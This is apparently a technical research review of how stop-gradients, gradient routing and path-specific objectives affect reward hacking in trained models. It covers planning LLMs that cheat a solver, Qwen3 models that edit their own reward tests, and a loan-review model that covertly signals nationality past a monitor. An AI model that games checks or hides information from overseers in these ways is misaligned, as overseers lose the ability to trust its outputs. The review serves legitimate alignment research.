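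The extra connection had a small and inconsistent effect on the final scores. Across three generators and five scores, the bridged version did better in 10 of 15 comparisons, including all five on FLUX.1-dev but only two of five on FLUX.2-Klein-base. Four of the five scores came from reward models that weren't used to train the generator. Both versions improved all of these scores over the original generators, so the gains weren't entirely specific to the training reward. But the scores tend to rise and fall together and can miss the same flaws.

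Part of FlowBP's lead over older methods came from a change in the forward pass. FlowBP scores the finished image, while some of the older methods score an estimate of it. Making only this change to ReFL, an earlier method that trains through one random step, raised its HPSv2.1 score on FLUX.1-dev from 0.3930 to 0.3993. FlowBP-Sparse scored 0.4081.

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) also favors a path of moderate length. With 50 generation steps, most of the gain in reward came from training on the last 10 to 15. Training on only those steps cut the time per update from 83.8 seconds to between 39 and 57 seconds.

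These experiments are more useful for learning how to train a generator than for tracing where its behavior came from. The developers add one reward and compare the result with the original model, so the source of the behavior is already clear. Changing the gradient's path affects how stable and accurate the gradient is, and because the steps share weights, it affects steps on both sides of the cut.

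### One network that generates and judges

A model that judges its own outputs may be harder to train into reward hacking, because a change that helps it cheat could also disrupt its judging. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for a 7-billion-parameter language model that turns written planning problems into formal code.

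A separate program, the solver, then searches for a plan. The model can cheat by writing an easier problem than the one described, for example by leaving out a goal. The same model has three roles:

- The Actor writes the code.
- The Judge predicts whether the solver will find a plan.
- The Editor repairs code that fails.

The Actor's reward is 1 if the solver succeeds and 0 otherwise, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Judge's score enters this reward as a number, so no gradient flows through it into the Actor. The roles affect each other's weights through a shared backbone, which holds about 95% of the parameters. The rest are in small heads specific to each role.

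To compare this design with three separate models, Zhang and colleagues define a hacking gradient,

g = ∇J − a∇C,

where J is the Actor's expected reward, C is the expected correctness of its output and a is a positive constant. A small change Δθ to the weights increases the reward by g · Δθ beyond what correctness explains. They ask how large this increase can be if Δθ has a length of at most 1.

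If the Actor has its own model with P parameters, Δθ can point in any direction, so the largest increase is the length of g. If g is a random vector with P independent components of standard deviation σ, its length is about σ√P. In the shared model, Δθ must leave the Judge and Editor unaffected, so only the h parameters in the Actor's head can change, and the bound falls to σ√h. The Actor's head has about 1.67% of the parameters, so for models of equal size the bound is lower by a factor of √(1/0.0167), or about 7.7.

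The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Local linearity.** The change is small enough that reward and correctness respond linearly.
- **Isotropic gradient.** The hacking gradient is random, with no preferred direction and the same σ in both designs.
- **Full coverage.** The Judge's and Editor's gradients together cover every direction in the backbone, so no change to it leaves both roles unaffected.

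The isotropic assumption fits reward hacking poorly because cheating often follows particular shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on solver success alone, 38% of its unfaithful but solvable outputs weakened the goal.

Full coverage is also hard to achieve, because a training run made about 12,000 solver calls, and one gradient per call could cover at most 12,000 of the backbone's billions of directions. If k directions remain uncovered, the bound becomes σ√(h + k), which could be almost as large as the bound for a separate model.

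The theorem's restriction to changes that leave the other roles unaffected is a bigger problem. Ordinary training adds the three losses together, so the Actor's loss can change the backbone even if this affects the Judge. Under the theorem's assumptions, the backbone can't change at all. This would limit honest improvements as much as hacking, because both would have to be made within the Actor's head. The Judge's loss might not counteract cheating anyway, since the Judge's training target is whether the solver succeeds, not whether the code matches the original problem.

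The experiments don't test the bound directly. On Mystery BlocksWorld, a set of block-stacking problems with disguised names, the shared model solved 71% and three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved none. A score of zero looks more like a failure to learn than reward hacking, because a model that hacked this reward would have a high solver success rate and a low rate of faithful solutions.

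The ablation figures also conflict with others in the same paper. With the Actor and Editor but no Judge, the reported success rate on these problems is 0%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a faithful success rate of 13% on them for the method without its Judge. Because a faithful success must also be a solver success, the faithful rate cannot be higher than the solver success rate.

There is better evidence that having a Judge reduces cheating. Across four types of planning problem, the share of solver successes that misrepresented the original task was 33.3% without the Judge and 6.4% with it. Removing the Judge takes away both its score and its gradient into the backbone, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

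The Judge's score might be enough. Among outputs that the solver accepted, faithful ones had an average score of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48. With a weight of 0.3, this difference adds about 0.08 to the reward for a faithful output.

A stop-gradient between the Judge's head and the backbone would separate the effect of the Judge's gradient from the effect of the score in the Actor's reward, provided the detached Judge still predicted equally well. If cheating rose, the Judge's gradient was probably helping to prevent it. If cheating stayed rare, the score would be the more likely explanation.

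## Reward hacking and weights shared across tasks

A reward on one prompt can change a language model's answers to all the others through shared weights, just as the three roles affected each other in the planning model. If the model hacks the reward on one prompt, it may have learned to do so from rewards on that prompt or from updates made on other prompts.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) separated these two sources in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, answers each of 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with a two-digit number. An automatic verifier rewards the right answer and one wrong answer per problem, which gives the model a shortcut.

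The universality of a shortcut is u = m/N, where N is the number of prompts and m is the number on which the verifier accepts that wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 97 for all 64 problems, u is 1. If it accepts 97 only for 3 × 7, and a different wrong answer for each of the other problems, u is 1/64. The verifier makes 64 errors in both cases, so counting its errors would not distinguish them.

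Li and colleagues measure hacking by the hack fraction, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, averaged over prompts. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the shortcut 10% of the time, the hack fraction is 20%. If training multiplies both probabilities by 1.8, to 72% and 18%, the hack fraction stays at 20%. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model ends up multiplying both probabilities by the same factor, because the verifier gives both answers the same reward. Any change in the hack fraction must therefore come from how training works in practice.

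### Own-prompt and cross-prompt updates

For plain gradient descent with very small steps, the rate of change in the log-probability of answer y to prompt x is

(1/N) Σₓ′ Cov[r(x′,y′), K(x,y; x′,y′)],

where r is the reward and the covariance is over the answers y′ that the model might give to prompt x′. K is the inner product of two gradients, those of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′), where π is the model's probability. It measures how much raising the probability of y′ on prompt x′ also raises that of y on prompt x. Li and colleagues take this decomposition from earlier work, including *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026).

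The term with x′ = x is the own-prompt term, and the others together form the cross-prompt term. If every prompt has its own weights, the gradients for two different prompts involve different weights, so K is zero for every such pair and the cross-prompt term is zero.

To see how this affects a shortcut, take a wrong answer h that the model gives with probability p on every prompt. Let V be the pass rate, the probability that the model earns the reward, and suppose K equals a positive constant κ when h appears on both prompts. The contribution of one prompt is then

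- κp(1 − V) if the verifier accepts h there
- −κpV if the verifier rejects h there.

The second contribution is negative because the policy update compares each reward with the average for that prompt. An answer that earns nothing is worse than average, and increasingly so as the pass rate rises. Averaged over all the prompts, the contributions come to

κp(u − V).

With a pass rate of 0.5, a shortcut that works on one of the 64 prompts gets a factor of 1/64 − 0.5 ≈ −0.48. The reward on that prompt makes the shortcut more likely, but updates from the other 63 make it less likely. A shortcut that works on every prompt gets a factor of +0.5. Sharing weights can therefore suppress shortcuts that work on few prompts and amplify those that work on many. The pass rate rises during training, so training can amplify a shortcut at first and suppress it later.

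This formula assumes that p, V and κ are the same for every prompt, but they varied. Li and colleagues compared it with the exact cross-prompt change on individual prompts and found that it predicted the direction correctly only 53% of the time. A version using the measured probabilities and gradients was right for 70% of individual prompts and 93% of the averages over prompts. The formula explains the general pattern, but developers can't use it to predict the universality at which a shortcut will start to grow.

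The formula's most important omission is where the model already tends to make the error. In the main experiment, the shortcut worked on only one prompt. The starting model gave it with a probability of about 3.3% on that prompt and 0.5% on the others, so the other prompts pushed its probability down less than the formula suggests.

To check this, Li and colleagues started from a model that gave one wrong answer with roughly equal probability on every prompt, then varied only which prompts the verifier accepted it on. The shared policy reduced the hack fraction by 0.049 more than a policy with separate parameters for each prompt when the verifier accepted the answer on one prompt, and by 0.069 more when it accepted the answer on half of them. Because the starting model was the same throughout, differences in it can't explain the suppression.

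### One shared policy or a copy for each prompt

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared the shared transformer with a table of separate parameters for each prompt. This changed the kind of model as well as whether prompts shared parameters, so they also ran a cleaner test with 64 separate copies of the transformer. All the copies started from the same checkpoint, and each trained on a single prompt for the same number of steps as the shared model.

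At the start of training, the cross-prompt term for the log-probability of the shortcut in the shared policy was 6.6 when u was 1/64 and 12.2 when u was 1. With separate weights, the term is exactly zero by design, so only the increase in the shared policy is informative.

The term is positive even for the rarest shortcut. This can happen because the hack fraction depends on the shortcut's probability relative to that of the right answer, and updates from other prompts can raise both. The measurement also comes from before the pass rate has risen.

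The results after training show the effect on hacking more directly. With each doubling of the number of prompts sharing a shortcut, the change in the hack fraction rose by an average of 0.0210 in the shared policy and 0.0019 in the copies. The paired difference over 10 seeds was 0.0191 (95% confidence interval 0.0082 to 0.0330). Over the six doublings from 1 prompt to 64, the total increase for the shared policy is about 0.13, roughly equal to the starting model's hack fraction of 0.128.

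Sharing weights lowered the odds of the shortcut against the right answer when the shortcut worked on one prompt and raised them when it worked on every prompt. The odds in the shared policy were about 0.37 times those in the copies, on geometric average, in the first case and about 8 times in the second.

The learning rate also affects whether hacking rises or falls compared with the starting model. The table shows the change in the shared policy's hack fraction under the Adam optimizer.

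| Learning rate | Shortcut works on 1 prompt | Shortcut works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Hacking was always more common with the universal shortcut, but a large enough learning rate amplified it even with the rare shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.001, which Li and colleagues' selection rule picked, the increase of 0.028 in the hack fraction is within the noise. Final hack fractions for the universal shortcut ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across ten seeds, and the median was below the starting value. There is therefore much stronger evidence that sharing weights makes hacking depend on how universal the shortcut is than there is for any particular amount of amplification.

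Giving each prompt its own copy of the policy changes more than a single gradient path. Like untied training, it removes shared learning, which here includes learning to multiply. It also gives each prompt 101,706 parameters of its own. Adam adds another difference, because each copy can take a full step for one prompt, while the shared policy takes one step divided among 64 prompts.

These differences make it hard to compare the amount of hacking at a single level of universality. They matter less for the slope, because a copy never trains on the other prompts and so can't learn where else its shortcut works. The copies' slope could differ from zero only because the starting models differed slightly, and the measured slope is small, so this accounts for little. The steeper slope in the shared policy must come from sharing weights.

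But sharing includes every update from every other prompt, for both the shortcut and the right answers. Some evidence suggests that the copies lost little shared learning in this task. At the start, the gradients for right answers on different prompts were almost unrelated (average cosine 0.03), while those for the universal shortcut were more similar (0.29). Language models probably share far more between tasks than this model did between multiplication problems.

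A narrower experiment would keep one shared policy and set to zero only the penalty that a shortcut receives where the verifier rejects it. The model would still learn multiplication from all 64 prompts. If a rare shortcut then stopped declining, that penalty probably caused the original decline.

The result could help decide which verifier errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors. One fixed a shortcut shared by all the prompts, and the other fixed a different shortcut on each prompt. At a learning rate of 0.003, fixing the shared shortcut left the model 38 percentage points more accurate than fixing the separate ones. The gap was only 6 points when each prompt had its own parameters, so weight sharing probably accounts for most of it. At a learning rate of 0.001, the gap was 8 points and weight sharing had no clear effect.

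Li and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking and others don't. They haven't measured this mechanism in a large language model, and they planted their shortcuts during supervised training instead of letting the model discover them.

### Gradient routing

With separate copies, each prompt updates only its own weights. Gradient routing applies a similar restriction within one network. In the version Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the forward pass uses all the weights, but data-dependent masks limit which ones each example can update. The factor α on each connection (0 for a stop-gradient, 1 for ordinary backpropagation) can therefore differ between examples.

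In code, the method needs one line per layer:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    act = layer(x)
    x   = mask * act + (1 - mask) * detach(act)
```

If a layer outputs the activations (2, 5) and the mask for an example is (1, 0), the next layer still receives (2, 5). The gradient can flow back through the 2 to the weights that produced it, but not through the 5. Another example can use the mask (0, 1) and train the other half of the layer.

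Cloud and colleagues used this to make abilities removable. They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter language model and routed words from stories about forests and trees to the new neurons. Deleting these neurons after training made the model much worse at predicting such stories. The same deletion had a negligible effect on a control model trained with the extra neurons but no routing, so the routing had moved the ability into the new neurons.

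The mask blocks the gradient to the weights that produce an activation, but the next-layer weights that multiply that activation still learn, so they can serve as a substitute route. In the example, the gradient for a weight that multiplies the 5 is 5 times the error passed back from later layers, regardless of the mask. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) closes this route by computing the ordinary gradients and then setting them to zero for every weight an example may not update. It reports a better trade-off between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest.

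### Routing reward hacks into removable weights

Cloud and colleagues had tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning only on a 5 × 5 grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equaled a target. It could edit the test that determined its reward, so it could score well without solving the puzzle.

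Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The retain adapter is for behavior they want to keep, and the forget adapter is for behavior they will remove. An automatic check flags one kind of hack, and the flag determines which adapter each trajectory (one complete answer by the model) may update.

| Trajectory | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
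|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a hack | Both | None | Doubled |
| Not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| From a separate programming task without hacks | Retain only | Normal | None |

Flagging a trajectory doesn't change its reward. The retain adapter gets no update from a flagged trajectory, so Ward and colleagues double the forget adapter's update to keep the overall pressure toward the flagged behavior about the same. Adam's scaling would partly undo the doubling, so they compute that scaling from the gradient as it would be without routing.

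With both adapters on, the trained model used the flagged kind of hack in up to 38% of trajectories. Removing the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero. Without that adapter, the model also solved puzzles about 16 percentage points more often than the base model in a version of the task where hacking was impossible, so the retain adapter had learned something useful.

The most informative control had the same two adapters but let every trajectory update both. It solved the puzzles about as well as the routed model, but still hacked on roughly 22% of trajectories after the same adapter was removed, so deleting an adapter wasn't enough by itself to stop the hacking. Ward and colleagues trained the routed model with eight seeds and the control with three, and seed variation is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

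The forget adapter also stored more than the flagged behavior. In a different programming environment, the model hacked on 39.6% of problems with both adapters on, compared with 11.5% for the base model and 9.9% with the forget adapter removed. Most of these hacks were of a kind the puzzle task hadn't allowed. In four more distant variants of the test environments, hacking stayed near the base rate, but removing the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter had evidently stored some useful learning as well, as we would expect when unflagged trajectories update both adapters.

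### Where a behavior is stored and what produced it

Routing determines where the model stores what it learns from the flagged examples, so finding the hacking in the forget adapter confirms that the routing worked, but not that those examples caused the hacking. To support the causal claim, an experimenter has to compare the result with an unrouted control and check what the model learned from unflagged hacks.

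The unrouted control suggests that the retain adapter needed updates from flagged trajectories to learn to hack, since it hacked when it received them and hardly did so when it didn't. But the retain adapter trained alongside another adapter that was already producing hacks. Without the other adapter, it might have learned to hack from the unflagged trajectories. The routed and unrouted models also each generated their own training data, as the Dreamer agents did, so they didn't learn from the same examples.

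Ward and colleagues avoid the second problem in another experiment by using a fixed dataset. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half the solutions were hacks, and they labeled only 20% of these. The other 80% updated both adapters. When prompted to hack, the model with the forget adapter removed hacked on none of the 99 test tasks, while the unrouted control hacked on about 80% of them.

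Two results count against the idea that the labeled 20% taught the model to hack. A model trained without any of the labeled hacks was one of only two that hacked on more than about 5% of tasks without being told to, so the unlabeled hacks were enough to teach the behavior. The original model also hacked on about 30% of tasks when told to, before this training. The behavior disappeared when the adapter was removed, and only the labeled examples had trained that adapter and nothing else, but the routed model lost a tendency that those examples hadn't created. Ward and colleagues trained one model per method, but the gaps between methods with the hacking prompt are large.

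Cloud and colleagues had proposed an explanation, which they call absorption. Labeled examples first build features in the designated weights. These features also reduce the error on similar unlabeled examples, which leaves less error to train the same features in other weights. If this is right, a behavior's location can reflect which weights learned it first, even if most of the examples that reinforced it could have updated any weights.

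The best measurement of this comes from mislabeled data. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish to removable weights, but left some of it unlabeled. For comparison, they also trained ordinary models on different amounts of Spanish. With 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, the routed model performed as well on Spanish after removal as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The Spanish learned by the remaining weights was therefore equivalent to training on less than 1% of the unlabeled tokens. This share was between 0.5% and 2% for this model with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled.

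Gradients in the trained model are also consistent with absorption, since Spanish text produced much larger updates to the removable weights than English text. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size is again unreliable evidence. In small exploratory experiments, Ward and colleagues found no strong separation between their adapters.

They give two other reasons why unflagged hacks might have little effect on the retain adapter. First, a model that already earns reward from flagged hacks may rarely try other kinds, as happened with Qwen3-8B. That run therefore contained few mislabeled examples and can't test absorption well. Second, the forget adapter may already make unflagged hacks so likely that they produce only small updates.

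In six small environments, removing the forget adapter often cut hacking substantially even when the check caught only 10% of the hacks it was meant to detect. Those runs also penalized flagged hacks while training the retain adapter by itself, so routing may not explain the whole reduction. Which hacks are flagged can matter more than how many. When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged kinds of hack in an addition task, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after removal.

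A network can also have an ability it was never trained on. Cloud and colleagues trained an image-compressing network on only the digits 5–9, without routing or other constraints. A separate decoder could still rebuild 0–4 from the compressed images, with an average error of 0.08 per pixel, the same as when the network had trained on all ten digits.

The direct way to measure what a model learned from some data is to train another model without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this for several categories of children's stories. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training, which means much of the ability came from other stories. A routed model with the deadline module removed did as well as the ordinary model after 61% of its training. Across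 models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those from leaving out the data. Their method also switches modules off in the forward pass during training, so this agreement isn't evidence about blocking gradients alone.

Routing can change how much a model learns as well as where it stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues routed biology articles to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Even before they removed that part, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. With looser masks, it was as good as one trained with 30% less. A strictly routed model can therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary model learned the same material.

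## Incentives that do not travel by gradient

Stop-gradients and gradient routing control which weights a gradient can reach. But a stop-gradient does not prevent a training process from rewarding a behavior without a gradient path from the reward to that behavior. The process can, for example, keep the networks that score best, train a network on data that its own outputs have changed, or multiply an update by a reward that enters as a plain number.

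*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by making their tastes more predictable. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behavior would improve the score, and hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there. The paper examines whether a new training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive even with the loss or reward unchanged.

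### A test with two actions

Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did before. The reward depends on both actions:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

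Krueger and colleagues trained learners with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and counted only the immediate reward in each update. On average, every update then makes defection more likely. Defection is the intended behavior here because it shows the learner isn't giving up present reward to improve its future inputs. Learners trained this way almost always passed the test.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and repeats three steps after every interval of T updates:

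1. It scores each learner, here by its reward on the last step of the interval.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights.
3. It randomly changes the learners' training settings, here the learning rate.

The gradient updates still use only immediate reward, but the copying step favors learners that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability q has an average reward of (q − 1)/2. One that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45, so the first is more likely to be copied.

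When populations were large and the intervals between rounds of copying were short, the learners often failed the test by cooperating. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and a short interval leaves less time for the gradient to push them back toward defection before the next round.

A supervised version of the test gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging 0, so the best immediate prediction for both is 0. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be 0 on the next step. A second prediction of just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the next step's error on the first number. The next step's loss has no gradient path back to this prediction, and ordinary gradient descent passed the test. With population-based training, learners often gave up accuracy on the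 second number to make the first easier to predict.

### Correlation as a second source

Copying should favor cooperation when T is greater than 1, because a learner's score then reflects its own earlier actions. But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5 and gets copied over another learner. On the next step, the original defector earns only −0.5, because its previous action was a defection. If we continue the example, both defectors soon earn less than the cooperators, which then replace them. The correlation between a learner's current policy and the state that policy created is enough to make cooperation look better.

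Two control experiments separated the effect of a longer time scale from the effect of this correlation. In the first, the researchers replaced the copying step with an outer REINFORCE update that maximized the total reward over the last T steps. Learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

The second control used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, without copying or any outer update. It ignored future rewards and averaged the immediate rewards that had followed each action. If both previous actions were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But suppose that each action follows itself 90% of the time. The averages are then

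- defect: 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4
- cooperate: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

and cooperation looks better. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner mostly cooperated, and longer runs suggested that this could persist. Krueger and colleagues had to choose a favorable starting state and add one artificial memory of defection to get this result, and without such a start the learner always defected. The experiment therefore shows that data feedback can produce the behavior, but not that it often does.

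### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues remedy this with context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit, so cooperation no longer raises a learner's score relative to the others.

In most settings, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, but cooperation stayed as high as 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. Context swapping also removed the failures in Q-learning.

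It didn't work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a user would click and chose the one to show at the top. Showing a user an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who were more interested in the top article became more likely to return. The population of 20 recommenders used only the copying step, so selection acted directly on the weights.

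Copying made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Some of this change would happen without any incentive, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Copying was associated with more change at accuracies above 60% and less change below that. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

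When combined with copying, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. The researchers think the copies of the environment became too different as their users developed different interests. A recommender that suited one copy might then do badly in another.

### Path-specific effects

A designer can change which effects of the learner's actions count toward its score, instead of moving the learner. This requires defining the part of an effect that travels along a chosen path.

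Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works:

```
drug ---------------------------> recovery
drug --> headache --> aspirin --> recovery
```

The effect along the top path is the change in recovery if patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. More generally, a path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when a new value of the cause travels only along chosen arrows, and every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change.

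This differs from fixing a variable at the same value for everyone. Patients who would have taken aspirin anyway still take it. Pearl describes the operation as deactivating paths instead of holding variables constant.

Unlike the gradients from different paths, path-specific effects don't have to add up to the total effect. For example, suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, recovery is drug × aspirin. The drug's total effect is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, but its effect is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 along the direct path and 0 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 0 along the aspirin path.

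A causal graph also helps identify which variables an agent might have reason to control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves that an agent can benefit from controlling a variable only if a directed path leads from that variable to the agent's reward. The agent can exert this control through its own actions only if a directed path also leads from those actions to the variable.

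A system rewarded for correct predictions can gain reward by influencing the world. For example, if people read its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. One proposed remedy is to flip a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is always zero, so nothing that happens in the world can affect the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy, but nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect the world. In both cases, the system can't increase its reward by influencing the world.

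### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn Pearl's definition into a training objective. The designer chooses a variable to protect, such as users' preferences. The agent then learns from the effect its action would have on reward if that variable kept its natural distribution, which is the distribution it would have under some default behavior.

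Their example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, with a person standing on the shorter of two routes:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push the person | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

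An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific objective evaluates this plan as though the person were still on the path. In that case the short way is blocked and the plan earns 0, so an agent with this objective takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. It can respond to the person's position but gains nothing from changing it.

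A stop-gradient can't remove the incentive to push the person. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no gradient path through the person's position to cut. In a differentiable simulator, detaching the position would remove a derivative, but the agent would still receive a reward of 10 for taking the short way after a push. Training on sampled rewards or copying successful agents could therefore still favor pushing.

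The path-specific objective instead changes the value used in the calculation. Software records every operation in a network, so an experimenter can find a gradient path exactly. But a path-specific objective needs a causal model of the environment, including an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate the protected variable's natural value:

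- simulate how it would change under a trusted default policy
- use a rule for how it normally changes
- hold it at its current value.

The first is the most principled but needs a good simulator. Outside simulation, experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions.

They tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation. The recommenders still learned by gradient descent, but the score that determined which ones were copied now used estimates of users' natural interests instead of their actual interests. This comes close to ablating only the selection route. Over 100 seeds, all three versions reduced the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But the new score also favored recommenders that suited the estimated natural interests, which could have slowed the change in other ways.

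Some change remained in every version, even with random recommendations, because showing an article always increased interest in its topic. So removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behavior disappears. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also explain that context swapping had only weakened the incentive because learners eventually return to the same copies of the environment, where their earlier influence can still benefit them.

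### Credit from later steps

A simpler cut removes later rewards from the updates for earlier actions, with no need to model how the environment carries the effect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine such short-sighted updates with an overseer's judgment of whether each action seems useful for the future. For an agent that takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, and earns rewards r₁ and r₂, simplified updates are:

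- ordinary: (r₁ + r₂) ∇log π(a₁) + r₂ ∇log π(a₂)
- MONA: r₁ ∇log π(a₁) + r₂ ∇log π(a₂)

Here π is the probability the agent gives to each action, and each action's reward includes any approval from the overseer. The researchers split each episode into single steps before running the usual policy-gradient update.

The test used a language model that reviews invented loan applications. The model first summarizes an application, and a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the applicant from the summary alone. The reward for this decision is 1 if it matches a label and −1 if it doesn't. By design, nationality predicts the label perfectly, while income minus expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

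Both methods used the same rewards and were run with five seeds each. With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not the MONA model's.

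The comparison cleanly isolates the effect of removing the reward path. The model passed the summary to the second step as text, so no gradient could flow back through it. Ordinary training rewarded the hidden hints only by multiplying the summary's update by the later reward. MONA removes that multiplication, but the same weights write the summary and make the decision, so the decision reward can still change how the model writes. In this experiment, that evidently wasn't enough to produce the hints.

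The hints returned when the researchers made each summary's reward depend on the outcome again. They had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used its success as the approval for that summary. The model being trained then learned to convey nationality to the frozen one. The incentive reached the summary through rewards instead of gradients. Approval has to come from a judgment of the action itself, because approval based on results restores the credit that MONA removed.

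In a second environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score with two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's released data, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA's approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, so the overseer was unrealistically good. When Heath used a learned overseer instead, the best run still didn't cheat but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

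Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also used MONA to train a Camera Dropbox agent that always cheated, and the agent learned to stop. MONA therefore probably doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the cheat. But it can't prevent cheating within a single step, and an agent can still stumble on a multi-step cheat if the first step happens to earn a good immediate reward.

Selection could also restore the incentive to pursue later rewards. Krueger and colleagues' learners, like MONA agents, were trained with updates that ignored later rewards, but population-based training let those rewards influence behavior again by copying the learners that scored higher. A developer who trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would apply a weaker form of the same pressure.

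### When a behavior survives the cut

If a behavior survives a stop-gradient, the blocked loss or reward may still have produced it through selection, data feedback or sampled returns. An experimenter can hold these routes fixed or cut them, depending on the claim.

Holding the other routes fixed is enough to isolate what the gradient path contributes. Both runs should train on the same recorded data, count the same rewards for each action, and use settings and a stopping point chosen in advance. A difference between the runs then can't come from better data or more favorable selection in one of them.

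A signal can act through the non-gradient routes equally in both runs, so holding those routes fixed doesn't show that the signal had no part in a behavior. In the Dreamer ablation without reward gradients, for example, the reward still influenced the training data through the actor. To rule out the reward as a source of a feature in the world model, an experimenter would have to collect the data with a policy that had never learned from that reward, and choose the final model without looking at its game score.

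## When the ablation supports a causal claim

Even when an experimenter has dealt with selection, data feedback and sampled returns, a stop-gradient ablation shows only how much a measured behavior changes, on average, when training runs without one gradient path.

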